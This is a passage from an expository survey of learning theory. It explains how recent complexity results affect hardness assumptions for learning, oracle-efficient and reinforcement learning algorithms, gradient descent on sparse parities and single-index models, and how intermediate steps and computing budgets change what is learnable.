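Their sharpest result for this class assumed randomised ETH, under which there is a δ > 0 such that no learner with δn examples can finish in 2^(δn) steps. The new algorithm shows that this conclusion is false. The slow learner for this class uses a constant number of examples, and its only long step is solving the formula. It can speed up that step by rewriting the formula with three-part clauses, using a number of variables at most proportional to n. It can then find the first satisfying assignment by fixing one original variable at a time and running the new algorithm after each choice. This takes 2^(o(n)) steps in total, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. So for every δ > 0, when n is large enough, the learner uses fewer than δn examples and finishes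 in fewer than 2^(δn) steps.

The larger gaps lose their support too. To show that a fast learner needs about p(n) examples, for a polynomial p such as n^100, Blanc and colleagues assumed that some problem whose solutions can be checked in p(n) steps takes 2^(Ω(p(n))) steps to solve. Computational Complexity reports an observation by Bernardo Subercaseaux that contradicts this for every p. The new algorithms make it possible to replace T steps of checking a guessed solution by a deterministic search of

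2^(O(T · (log log T)³ / √(log T)))

steps, and this exponent also grows more slowly than T.

Most of the trade-off still holds with a weaker time bound. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis holds for randomised algorithms as well as deterministic ones, then for any γ > 0 no learner can succeed with n^(1−γ) examples and at most 2^(n^(1−γ)) steps. The theorem would turn such a learner into an algorithm for satisfiability that takes 2^(O(n^(1−γ))) steps, which is less than 2^(n^(1−γ/2)) for large n and so contradicts the hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a polynomial-time learner therefore needs more than n^(1−γ) examples for every γ > 0, while a slow learner needs only a constant number. The learner that memorises examples succeeds with a number proportional to n.

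The gap is still very wide, but its upper end is less exact. If satisfiability takes 2^(g(n)) steps and g(n) is much larger than log n, then by this argument a polynomial-time learner needs at least a constant times g(n) examples. Since the new algorithms keep g(n) below every fixed multiple of n, we can no longer use this argument to prove that the learner needs a number of examples proportional to n. Larger gaps, of nearly p(n) examples, would need a separate assumption that some problem whose solutions can be checked in p(n) steps takes about 2^(p(n)^(1−γ)) steps to solve for every γ > 0.

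The result that assumes only RP ≠ NP does not change, and neither does the equivalence that Blanc and colleagues derived from it.

### The Unique Games theorem

Another result of October 2026 strengthened some hardness claims. In a *unique game*, each constraint involves two variables, and the value of either one determines the value of the other. One example is a system of equations like x − y = 2 modulo 5. If all the equations can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by trying each of the five values for one variable and following the equations to the others. If only 99% can hold, a wrong equation can make every value derived from it wrong, much as wrong labels spoil Gaussian elimination.

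In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that, if the variables have enough possible values, it is NP-hard to distinguish unique games in which almost all constraints can hold together from those in which almost none can. Many later results assumed this *Unique Games Conjecture*. The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a proof, formalised in Lean, that 3-SAT reduces to unique games in polynomial time. Any problem that was hard under the conjecture is now hard unless P = NP. Fortnow notes that none of the results in the collection brings us closer to settling P versus NP.

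*Hardness Results for Agnostically Learning Low-Degree Polynomial Threshold Functions* (Diakonikolas, O'Donnell, Servedio and Wu, 2011) applied the conjecture to learning rules that compare a polynomial of fixed degree d with a threshold. Under the conjecture, no fast algorithm can find such a rule that is right on 51% of the examples, even if another one is right on 99%. *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* showed in 2017, before the new proof, that this task is NP-hard even when the rule that is right on 99% is a halfspace. A halfspace is a threshold rule of degree 1, so the general task is NP-hard too.

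In *Beating the Random Ordering is Hard* (2008), Guruswami, Manokaran and Raghavendra proved that, under the conjecture, no fast algorithm can find a ranking that agrees with 51% of a list of comparisons, even if some ranking agrees with 99%. For any ranking, either it or its reverse agrees with at least half of the comparisons. Doing noticeably better than guessing is therefore NP-hard in the worst case for a learner that must output a ranking. The improper learner of Hazan, Kale and Shalev-Shwartz is fast and still comes close to 99%, because its predictions about different pairs do not have to fit into one ranking.

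For improper learners, the strongest evidence still comes from average-case assumptions, and above all from lattices.

### Lattices with and without symmetry

In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack that solves certain problems about structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time. Symmetry in these lattices lets a few numbers describe many. For example, shifting the entries of the row (a, b, c, d) and changing a sign may give the next row, (−d, a, b, c), and doing so again gives (−c, −d, a, b). A table with 1,000 rows of 1,000 numbers can then be stored as 1,000 numbers instead of a million, which keeps encryption keys short. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but the panel expects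 the attack to improve.

The learning results do not depend on this symmetry. Regev's proof that LWE is hard starts from problems about arbitrary lattices. Ordinary or continuous LWE is the basis for Tiegel's bound for noisy halfspaces, the Gaussian halfspace bounds of Diakonikolas and colleagues and of Huang and Juba, and the result of Li and colleagues for networks with one hidden layer. Klivans and Sherstov's result for intersections of halfspaces uses Regev's cryptosystems, which are also unstructured. An algorithm for structured lattices, which are a special case, need not work on arbitrary ones.

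A quantum algorithm for arbitrary lattices would weaken the case for hardness more. Regev's reduction uses a quantum computer, so it supports the hardness of LWE only if the lattice problems are hard for quantum computers. If they were not, LWE might still be hard for ordinary computers, in which case the learning results would still hold for learners on ordinary computers. But researchers would have to assume the hardness of LWE directly, without Regev's worst-case justification. Basu and Sabin report that in late November Aaronson was "virtually certain", based on several sources, that AI companies were holding back major results on cryptography.

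## Counting calls to an optimiser instead of running time

Empirical risk minimisation is NP-hard for many classes, yet people who train models often find rules with low training error. Some theorists therefore compromise between ignoring running time and counting all of it. They assume there is a routine for the minimisation, called an *oracle*, and count each call to it as one step. An algorithm is *oracle-efficient* if it makes polynomially many calls and does polynomially many other operations.

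For ordinary PAC learning, the assumption removes the whole computational problem. With the class of 300-bit rules, a learner draws 4,251 examples and makes one call, and the search through 2^300 rules happens inside that call. A much weaker oracle, which only indicates whether some rule in the class fits a given list of examples, would also be enough. *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, 2025) cites a result of Daskalakis and Golowich that a randomised learner making polynomially many calls to this weaker oracle needs only slightly more examples than usual.

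Counting calls is more informative when the learner has to do more than fit one fixed sample, because the count then measures how hard the rest of the task is when fitting is easy. But the value of the result depends on the optimiser, or oracle, that it assumes. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, complain that almost every new algorithm for one standard problem in reinforcement learning uses a new set of oracles. Some of these oracles minimise over one set of choices while maximising over another, which is harder in practice than plain minimisation.

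### Examples that arrive one at a time

In *online learning*, the learner must predict each label before seeing it, and an adversary may choose the cases and labels. *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) considers a learner with N "experts", which could be all the rules in a class. In each round the learner follows one expert and incurs that expert's loss, a number between 0 and 1. The learner's *average regret* is its average loss minus the average loss of the expert with the lowest total loss.

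A learner that always follows the expert with the smallest total loss so far can fail badly. Suppose expert A loses 1/2 in the first round and expert B loses nothing. From then on, whichever expert is ahead loses 1 and the other loses nothing, so the lead changes every round. The learner loses 1 in every round after the first, while A and B each lose about half as much in total.

The standard remedy, *multiplicative weights*, gives each expert a weight that shrinks with each loss, and picks experts at random in proportion to their weights. It brings the average regret below ε in about (log N)/ε² rounds. Learning from random examples also requires a number of examples that grows with log N. But multiplicative weights updates all N weights in every round.

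Hazan and Koren add a perfect optimiser that takes any weighted list of past rounds and returns the best expert for it in one step. A second oracle gives the loss of any expert in any round. With both, total time falls from about N/ε² to about √N/ε², and no algorithm can improve on √N by more than logarithmic factors. For the 300-bit rules, √N is about 1.4 × 10^45.

Their algorithm focuses on experts that lead at some point. If at most √N experts ever lead, it only has to track those. If more do, a random sample of about √N experts probably contains one of the last √N leaders. The algorithm competes with the sample until that expert takes the lead, after which few leaders remain to track. Each round takes little time, but the algorithm needs about √N/ε² rounds.

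The lower bound comes from a search problem that David Aldous studied in 1983. Each of the N corners of a high-dimensional cube has a number, and every corner except the highest has a neighbour with a higher number. The task is to determine whether the highest number is odd or even. One method inspects √N random corners and climbs from the highest of them. That corner is probably among the top √N or so, so the climb takes about √N steps. Aldous showed that no method can do much better. Hazan and Koren construct a game in which each call to the optimiser amounts to one step of the climb. Their bound counts queries, so it needs no hardness assumption.

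The bound applies only to learners that get all their information about the losses from the oracles. For example, if the losses are linear functions in a low-dimensional space, a method by Kalai and Vempala takes time polynomial in log N.

Relying on an optimiser can also increase the number of mistakes. When some rule in the class is perfect, a learner with unlimited computing can make at most d mistakes, where d is the class's *Littlestone dimension*. The algorithm that achieves this has to compute Littlestone dimensions repeatedly, and even approximating them is intractable. Attias and colleagues proved that a learner that has access to the class only through an ERM oracle must make at least about 2^d mistakes, however many calls it makes. For d = 20, that is about a million mistakes instead of 20, ignoring constants. A learner that is given all the cases in advance, without their labels,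 can avoid this exponential increase. It can use the oracle to list every labelling that the class allows on those cases, which takes polynomially many calls when the VC dimension is fixed.

Online learning can also be hard when the learner isn't restricted to oracle calls. Blanc and colleagues adapted their satisfiability-based class to online learning and showed that, if RP ≠ NP, no polynomial-time learner achieves the optimal number of mistakes.

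### OLIVE

In *reinforcement learning*, the learner is an agent whose actions determine what data it gets. Each episode has H steps, and at each step the agent observes something, such as a camera image, chooses an action and receives a reward. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. A *value function* g maps each observation x to a prediction of the total reward still to come. For the best policy, the correct value of x equals the expected reward of the next action plus the expected value of the next observation. This is one form of the *Bellman equation*.

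Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*, introduced an algorithm, later known as OLIVE, that needs few episodes even if the number of possible observations is infinite. It starts with a class of candidate pairs, each consisting of a value function and a policy, and repeats three steps:

1. Among the pairs that satisfy all constraints so far, choose the one that predicts the highest total reward.
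2. Run its policy for many episodes. If the policy earns about as much as predicted, stop.
3. Otherwise, find a step h at which the average of g(x_h) − r_h − g(x_(h+1)) is not zero, where r_h is the reward. Collect data there with random actions, and require every later pair to have an average error of zero on these data.

If the class contains the correct pair, that pair satisfies every constraint, so the highest prediction is never below the best achievable reward. A policy that earns what its value function predicts is therefore optimal. If it earns less, step 3 always finds an error, because the value terms cancel when we add up the errors over an episode:

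E[Σ (g(x_h) − r_h − g(x_(h+1)))] = E[g(x₁)] − E[Σ r_h].

The right-hand side is the predicted reward minus the actual one, so if it is positive, at least one step has a non-zero average error.

The number of rounds depends on the *Bellman rank*. Each step h has a table with a row for every policy that could bring the agent to that step and a column for every candidate pair. Each entry is the pair's average error on the observations the policy reaches. The Bellman rank M is the largest rank of these tables. A newly rejected pair has zero error in the rows OLIVE has already used for that step and a non-zero error in the new row, so the new row is linearly independent of the old ones. With exact averages, OLIVE therefore adds at most M constraints per step. For M = 5 and H = 10, it stops after at most 50 constraints.

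The slow step is choosing the pair with the highest prediction, because the original algorithm goes through all the candidates. In *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations*, Dann, Agarwal and colleagues (2018) asked whether standard optimisers could replace this search. They allowed three: one finds the policy with the lowest total loss, given a list of observations with a loss for each action, one solves linear programs over value functions, and one fits value functions by least squares. The first task is NP-hard in the worst case, but it reduces to ordinary classification, for which practical methods exist.

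OLIVE is not oracle-efficient unless P = NP. The proof uses problems with so few states that an algorithm can store a separate value and action for each. All three oracles run in polynomial time on these problems. For example, an algorithm can find the policy with the lowest total cost by adding up each action's costs in each state and picking the action with the smallest sum. But choosing OLIVE's next pair is NP-hard even here. If polynomially many oracle calls were enough to choose the pair, the choice would take polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

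This rules out an efficient version of OLIVE, but other algorithms already solve such small problems quickly. Dann and colleagues also present VALOR, an oracle-efficient algorithm for environments with few hidden states, where taking a given action in a given hidden state always leads to the same next one. VALOR avoids OLIVE's joint search by estimating the values of later steps first and then choosing a policy with those values fixed. Its guarantee is still far from practical. With 10 hidden states per step, 10 steps, 4 actions and a tolerance of 0.1, the bounds are about 50,000 oracle calls and 4 × 10^16 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

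### Problems with no fast algorithm at all

Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, studied problems where the optimal values are weighted sums of d known features. The number of interactions an agent needs to find a good policy is polynomial in d, but they proved that no polynomial-time algorithm finds one unless NP = RP. This hardness result holds even with two actions and deterministic transitions.

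The proof starts from a 3-CNF formula with at most one satisfying assignment. Each state is an assignment of truth values to the formula's variables. The agent receives a clause that the current assignment violates, and each of its three actions flips one of the clause's variables. (A small change reduces the three actions to two.) If a satisfying assignment exists, it differs from the current one in at least one of those three variables, so at least one action brings the agent closer to it.

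An agent earns a large reward for reaching the solution. If it runs out of time first, it gets a reward with a tiny probability that depends on its distance from the solution. These rewards make the optimal value a low-degree polynomial in the truth values, that is, a weighted sum of products of a few variables. The products are the known features, and the unknown weights encode the solution.

A polynomial-time agent will almost certainly never receive one of the tiny rewards, so someone who doesn't know the solution can simulate the environment by always giving zero reward when time runs out. A good policy has to reach the solution, so a polynomial-time agent that finds such a policy would solve the formula. Valiant and Vazirani showed in 1985 that a fast randomised algorithm for solving formulas with at most one solution would put all of NP in RP.

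The randomness of the rewards is essential, because with deterministic rewards an earlier algorithm would need only about dH steps. Noise makes the same kind of difference for parity functions.

*Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) raised the lower bound to roughly exp(min(d, H)^(1/4)) steps, assuming randomised ETH. Anthropic's deterministic algorithm has since refuted that assumption. The paper's reduction is still valid, so a bound with a slightly smaller exponent should follow if the Satisfiability Hypothesis holds for randomised algorithms. The 2022 theorem is unaffected because it needs only RP ≠ NP.

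### Exploration and prediction

These lower bounds leave open whether reinforcement learning is harder than prediction or is hard only because prediction is. Golowich and colleagues separated the two problems using *block MDPs*. A Markov decision process (MDP) is an environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In a block MDP, the agent sees rich observations, such as images, but the environment has only a few hidden states. An unknown decoder from a class Φ maps each observation to its hidden state. The number of episodes needed grows only polynomially with log|Φ|, H and the numbers of hidden states and actions.

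The natural oracle here is regression, which predicts a label whose average depends only on the hidden state. A fast reinforcement learner for block MDPs would also yield a fast regression method, so assuming this oracle adds no requirement that the task doesn't already have. Golowich and colleagues showed that this oracle is probably not enough. They assumed that the time to learn noisy parity grows faster than any polynomial in 1/δ when each label is wrong with probability 1/2 − δ. Under that assumption, they showed that, for any polynomial factor, there are block MDPs in which exploring takes longer than regression by at least that factor.

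A two-step version shows why. The hidden state is a bit b. Each observation contains a noisy parity example with b added to its label, and an encrypted copy of b, so the observation determines the hidden state. Suppose the parity labels are right 51% of the time before b is added. In regression, the training labels can reveal b, and subtracting it recovers the original parity examples. An exploring agent never sees b, but it can add the parity examples from an episode's two observations, correcting for its own action, so that b cancels. This also combines their errors, so the resulting labels are right only 50.02% of the time. The full proof needs longer episodes, because in two steps even random actions reach every hidden state often.

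A second theorem assumes the agent can call a regression oracle, and doesn't count the oracle's running time. If sufficiently strong pseudorandom permutations exist, there are block MDPs for which the agent still needs exponential time, unless the oracle is exponentially accurate. In these problems, every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same distribution over hidden states, so comparing the results of different sequences gives the agent no useful labels to pass to the oracle. Regression is enough, however, if hidden states change deterministically, or if the agent starts with data that cover the environment well.

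Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, study an oracle for *two-context regression*, which predicts a label that depends on the hidden states of two observations, for example whether the second came right after the first. Under a mild condition, this oracle is enough to explore block MDPs efficiently, and any efficient exploration method can also be used to perform two-context regression. If the agent can return to any earlier observation, as in a simulator with saved states, ordinary regression is enough. For the more general *low-rank MDPs*, Rohatgi and Foster give cryptographic evidence that the corresponding regression oracle is too weak even with such resets. They attribute this to the same source of difficulty that makes halfspaces hard to learn from noisy labels.

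### Algorithms from 2026

Other researchers have looked for conditions under which the whole computation is fast, with no oracle. One such condition, *linear Bellman completeness*, is stronger than requiring the optimal values to be linear. Computing the best immediate reward plus expected next value from any linear value function must give another linear function. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm under this condition when states change deterministically. States also change deterministically in the hard problems of Kane and colleagues, so completeness explains the difference in difficulty. In 2024, Golowich and Moitra had already found an efficient algorithm that allows random changes of state if the number of actions is constant.

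*Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) instead assumes that every policy has a linear value function, and again obtains an efficient algorithm when state changes are deterministic. If they are random, no algorithm for the standard online setting is known to be efficient in both interactions and running time.

For low-rank MDPs, *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (2026) presents a provably efficient *actor-critic* method, which alternates between estimating a policy's value and improving the policy. Methods for broader classes of problems need few interactions but are typically intractable. One such method, from 2025, depends on an oracle for constrained planning. Like the first step of OLIVE, this oracle must find the most promising policy among all candidates that satisfy the constraints.

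## What gradient descent can find and how long it takes

Oracle-efficient algorithms leave the fitting to an assumed optimiser. For neural networks, people in practice use *gradient descent*, which starts with random weights and repeatedly changes them in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. *Stochastic* gradient descent (SGD) estimates this direction from a small batch of examples at each step. In the worst case, fitting is hard even for a tiny network. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network of three threshold units, two of which read the n inputs and feed the third, can fit a given set of labelled examples. Yet people routinely train networks with billions of weights to low error.

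Part of the explanation is that the theorem concerns proper learning, which requires the answer to be a three-unit network. A wider network can fit the same examples easily. With one hidden unit per example and a smooth response such as a sigmoid, one can choose the hidden weights at random and solve linear equations for the output weights. For 5,000 examples this takes about 10^11 steps, or about two minutes at a billion steps per second. But the method fits random labels equally well, so its ability to fit the examples doesn't explain why trained networks predict new cases.

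The theorem also concerns worst-case data, which real data may not resemble. Because "real data" is hard to define, many theorists choose a simple distribution and a specific target and analyse gradient descent itself.

### Sparse parity functions

A *k-sparse parity* is a parity function whose secret subset contains only k of the n bits. With n = 100 and k = 6 there are 1,192,052,400 possible subsets, so identifying the right one takes about 30 bits of information. Each correctly labelled example rules out about half of the wrong subsets, and by the union bound 37 examples are enough to identify the right subset with 99% confidence.

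Gaussian elimination finds the subset quickly. Gradient descent, however, works with averages over examples, so when its gradients are noisy, the lower bounds for statistical query algorithms apply to it and its total computation must grow roughly like n^k. If some labels are wrong, researchers believe that every algorithm needs time n^(ck) for some constant c > 0.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, tested whether ordinary networks can solve this problem. They used n = 10, 20 or 30 bits, k = 2, 3 or 4, and fresh random examples at every step. Their 15 main network designs ranged from single neurons to two-layer networks with 1,000 hidden units, and their batches from 1 to 1,024 examples. For every combination of settings, at least 5 of 25 runs at some learning rate reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. Transformers, the type of network behind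 most language models, also succeeded with batches of at least 16 examples. On these small problems, the number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, but it grew faster for larger n.

In most runs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose suddenly. Three observations contradict the apparent explanation that training is a random search that eventually gets lucky. A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million runs did. Runs from the same starting weights took similar times even when they used different examples. A random search with r times as many hidden units should also finish about r times sooner, but widths of up to 3 million brought no such speed-up.

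### The signal in the first gradient

Barak and colleagues found that the gradient contains a weak signal about the secret subset from the start. If the bits and labels are written as 1 and −1, the label is the product of the k relevant bits. Suppose a hidden unit adds up all the bits and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Apart from its sign, the gradient for the weight on bit i is then the average of the label times bit i, counting the product as 0 whenever the sum is not positive.

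Multiplying the label by bit i leaves a product of k − 1 bits if bit i is relevant, because the bit cancels, and a product of k + 1 bits if it is irrelevant. Both products are slightly correlated with whether the sum of all the bits is positive, but the shorter one is more correlated. For n = 101 bits and k = 6, the calculated gradient is about 1.2 × 10^(−5) for each relevant bit and 6.5 × 10^(−7) for each of the others. This difference reveals the subset, but detecting it requires averaging over several billion examples. In general, the number of examples needed grows like n^(k−1).

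Barak and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with one choice of starting weights learns sparse parities in this way, using batches of about n^k examples. The theorem does not cover the much smaller batches that worked in their experiments.

They explain the plateau with a simpler network that multiplies k weighted sums, each covering a separate block of bits with one relevant bit. The gradient for a relevant weight is the product of the relevant weights in the other blocks. If all weights start at 1 and the gradients are exact, each relevant weight w grows at the rate w^(k−1), slowly at first and then explosively, while the other weights stay at 1. With 100 bits and k = 4, the error starts at 49.97% and is still above 38% after 96% of the time it takes to reach zero. The relevant weights grow throughout the plateau, but at first they are too small to affect the predictions much.

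Standard networks also learned the parity of 3 out of 50 bits when 49% of the labels were flipped at random. Gaussian elimination fails on such data, so the networks could not have learned the parity that way.

### Trading data for width

When every step uses fresh examples, more steps also mean more data. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, separated the two by training on fixed data sets. Their lower bound combines four quantities: the number of weights r, the number of steps T, the error τ in each gradient and the probability of success δ. To learn every k-sparse parity, gradient descent needs

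r · T / (τ² · δ) > ½ · (number of subsets of size k).

Keeping the gradient error below τ takes about 1/τ² examples, up to a logarithmic factor. A larger network, more steps or accepting a low chance of success can therefore make up for a shortage of data. The bound is far from predicting actual training time. For n = 100, k = 6 and 1,000 examples, a network with 10,000 weights satisfies it after about 60 steps.

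To show how width can replace data, Edelman and colleagues start each hidden unit with connections to only s random inputs. Suppose n = 100, k = 4 and s = 20. About one unit in 809 is connected to all four relevant bits. In that unit, gradient descent has to distinguish them from only 16 others, which reduces the main factor in the number of examples from n^(k−1), or 1,000,000, to s^(k−1), or 8,000. A wide network probably contains a few such units, and gradient descent strengthens them. All the weights can change during training, so the network isn't restricted to its initial connections.

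The experiments consisted of about 200,000 training runs with 50 to 300 bits, k = 3 or 4, between 100 and a million examples, and between 10 and 100,000 hidden units. A run succeeded if its test error fell to 10% or less within 100,000 steps. Wider networks succeeded more often, and with less data, in every setting. Classical bounds based on the size of the hypothesis class suggest the opposite, since a larger network can fit more wrong rules. With barely enough data, some networks fitted the training examples long before they could predict new ones, a delay known as *grokking*. More data usually helped, but in some settings it made success less likely, a result that Edelman and colleagues do not explain.

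Barak and colleagues found that the benefit of width levels off when fresh data are unlimited. With a fixed data set, extra width also helps by raising the chance that at least one unit can learn from the few examples available.

Many proofs that wide networks train successfully assume a network so wide that its weights barely move, which makes training equivalent to finding the best weighted sum of fixed features. Zhao notes that such a theorem may explain why training converges without explaining how networks learn features. This distinction matters for sparse parity, where, according to Edelman and colleagues, methods with fixed features need about n^k examples to achieve a small squared error, whatever the width.

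They also tried wide networks with sparse starting connections on 16 real data sets in table form, from fields such as finance and physics. On the full data, these networks had lower error than random forests, a standard method that combines many decision trees, on seven of the 16 tasks. With only 1% of the data, the random forests had lower error on 14. The advantage of width on parity functions therefore carries over only partly to real data.

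### Targets that depend on one direction

In a parity function, no group of fewer than k bits contains any information about the label. Other targets give a stronger signal at the start, and for some of them the strength can be calculated. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, study labels of the form y = f(z) plus noise, where z is the coordinate of a Gaussian input along an unknown direction in N dimensions. The learner knows f and has to find the direction.

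Let m be the correlation between the learner's current guess and the true direction. For a random guess, m is only about 1/√N. The gradient there depends on which *Hermite polynomials* f is correlated with. These polynomials start with z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z, and are uncorrelated with one another for Gaussian z. The *information exponent* k of f is the degree of the first one correlated with f. When m is small, the gradient is proportional to m^(k−1).

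A short calculation then gives the number of examples when k is at least 3. With step size δ, each example increases m by about (δ/N) · m^(k−1). To grow from 1/√N to a noticeable size, m needs about

T = (N/δ) · N^((k−2)/2)

examples. Meanwhile the random errors in the gradients add up to about δ√T/N, which has to stay below the initial signal of 1/√N. The step size can therefore be at most √(N/T), and substituting this into the formula makes T about N^(k−1).

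A small change in f can greatly change the number of examples needed. The function z³ has information exponent 1 because it is correlated with z, so a number of examples proportional to N is enough. Subtracting 3z removes this correlation and raises the exponent to 3. For N = 3,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of examples needed rises from 3,000 to 9 million. Almost all of the 9 million are used to find a direction slightly better than a random guess. From there, a number proportional to N is enough for any f that the theorem covers.

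### Reusing examples

The information exponent measures how hard a problem is for an algorithm that uses each example once. With squared error, the label of a fresh example appears in the gradient only multiplied by some function of the input. Transforming the labels first can make the problem much easier. For example, if y = z³ − 3z with no noise, labels are above 2 only when z is above 2, and below −2 only when z is below −2. If the learner replaces labels above 2 with 1, labels below −2 with −1, and all others with 0, the new labels are correlated with z, so the information exponent falls from 3 to 1.

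Using an example twice can have a similar effect without a hand-designed transformation. The first step changes the network's response to that example by an amount that depends on the label. The second gradient depends on both the response and the label, so it can contain the label's square or another nonlinear function of it. In 2024 Yatin Dandi and co-authors showed that gradient descent with repeated batches can learn, from about N examples, many targets that require far more examples in a single pass.

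In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) define the *generative exponent* k* as the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. They prove that when k* is at least 2, statistical query algorithms need about N^(k*/2) examples to find the direction in polynomial time, and they give a fast algorithm that succeeds with that many. With unlimited computing, a number of examples proportional to N is always enough, so a gap that grows with N appears only when k* is above 2. Low-degree calculations give the same threshold, but lattice methods can succeed with fewer examples for some targets without noise.

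For noiseless polynomials, k* is at most 2, because a very large label can occur only when z is far from 0, so a transformation that keeps only the largest labels is correlated with z². The function z² · e^(−z²) has k* = 4. Its values stay between 0 and about 0.37, so it has no very large labels, and a typical label could come from one value of |z| below 1 or another above 1. For a given label, the average of z² − 1 over these possibilities is exactly zero, so no transformation of the label is correlated with z². In 1,000 dimensions, a fast algorithm of this kind needs about a million examples to learn this function, while exhaustive search needs a number proportional to the dimension.

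*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that large gaps can also appear when the generative exponent k* is small, if the labels are very noisy.

### Several directions and broken trade-offs

When a target depends on several unknown directions, the order in which the learner finds them matters. Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz (2026), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis*, give the example

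y = z₁ + z₁z₂z₃,

where each z is the sign of the input's coordinate along one of three directions. A method that looks for all three at once needs about N^(3/2) examples. It is better to find the first direction from the term z₁ alone. Once z₁ is known, the rest of the label depends on the product z₂z₃, which is easier to find than a product of three signs. The two steps together need only about N examples. For N = 10,000, that is 10,000 instead of a million, ignoring constants.

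Sometimes one order saves data and another saves time. In a second example, the inputs have 100 dimensions, and each label follows one of two parity functions, apart from some noise. One label in 1,000 is the product of the signs along four directions. The rest are the product of the signs along eight directions, two of which are also among the four. The learner isn't given the information about which function produced each label.

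It can find the eight directions first. Nearly all labels contain information about them, but the search is long, so the whole procedure takes about 10^8 examples and 10^16 steps. Alternatively, it can start with the four. This search is simpler but relies on a rare signal, so it takes about 10^10 examples and 10^14 steps. (Both estimates leave out constants and logarithms.) No method in this family has requirements between these two, so a learner with 10^9 examples still needs about 10^16 steps, and the running time drops only when it has about 10^10 examples.

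Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz also prove lower bounds that match both procedures. They derive the bound on the number of examples from low-degree polynomials and the bound on running time from statistical queries. The bounds therefore rule out a method that is best in both respects only to the extent that one trusts these two models.

Routine data preparation can change the running time. Many people rescale every input to length 1 before training. For a target with a single direction and k* = 4, this leaves the number of examples needed at about N² but raises the best running time from about N³ to N⁴, or from 10^9 to 10^12 steps in 1,000 dimensions. An input's length alone gives no information about the hidden direction, but a fast algorithm can use it together with the label.

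### Learning from intermediate steps

In y = z₁ + z₁z₂z₃, the easy term z₁ helps the learner find the hard term z₁z₂z₃. A teacher can give similar help by showing the steps of a computation as well as the answer.

For a sparse parity with n = 100 and k = 6, suppose that each training example includes the product of the first two relevant bits, then the product of the first three, and so on up to the label. At each step, the learner only has to find two bits or earlier products that multiply to give the next product in every example. There are 4,950 pairs to try for the first step and 25,760 for all five steps. Without the intermediate products, a search over subsets of six bits has 1.19 billion candidates.

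In 2023 Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved that including intermediate results in the training data can make an intractable problem tractable for a neural network. Gradient-based methods cannot learn parities of half the input bits in polynomial time from inputs and answers alone. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, can learn them in polynomial time if the training sequences include the intermediate results. The same holds for any task that breaks down into polynomially many simple steps, each of which depends on only a few earlier results.

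Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki extended the analysis to a one-layer transformer in 2024. If the model receives the correct earlier steps while it learns each new one, a single gradient step is enough to learn a sparse parity. A model that has to generate the earlier steps itself can carry errors into later steps, but Kim and Suzuki showed that training is still efficient if additional data let the model check its intermediate results.

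Nirmit Joshi and co-authors (2025) studied separately how seeing intermediate steps affects the number of examples needed and the running time. In their model, one unknown rule repeatedly produces the next symbol from the symbols so far until it produces the answer. If the rule comes from a finite class, the usual bound on the number of examples is the same whether or not the examples show the steps, because each rule determines one way of turning questions into answers. But seeing the steps can greatly reduce running time. When the rule is a halfspace, each visible step gives one linear inequality for its weights, so linear programming finds a rule that fits. With only questions and answers, the problem is intractable if circuits with a few layers of threshold gates are hard to learn, as standard cryptographic assumptions imply.

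Giving the learner intermediate steps that it could have computed itself does not remove this kind of hardness. In Kearns and Valiant's RSA example, the learner receives the encrypted message 13 and its repeated squares modulo 55, which are 4, 16, 36 and 31, and decryption stays hard. If the examples also showed the running products during decryption, 13, 52, 2 and 7, the learner could tell which squares the secret exponent selects, because each product after the first is the previous one multiplied by 4, 36 or 31. But only someone who already knows the exponent can write down these products.

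## Dividing a fixed computing budget between model size and data

People who train models have a fixed number of computer-hours and must decide whether to use them for a larger model, more examples or more careful optimisation. They seldom ask whether their task takes polynomial time. In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet (2008) included the division of computing time in the learning guarantee by limiting running time as well as the number of examples.

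### Three parts of the error

As before, L is the true error and h* is the best rule in the hypothesis class. Let g* be the best predictor of any kind, h_m the rule that ERM would choose from m examples, and h the rule that the optimiser actually returns. The excess error of h is then a sum of three differences:

L(h) − L(g*) = [L(h*) − L(g*)] + [L(h_m) − L(h*)] + [L(h) − L(h_m)].

The first is the *approximation error*, which arises because the class may not contain the best predictor. The second is the *estimation error*, which comes from having limited data. The third is the *optimisation error*, which comes from stopping the optimiser before it reaches the minimum.

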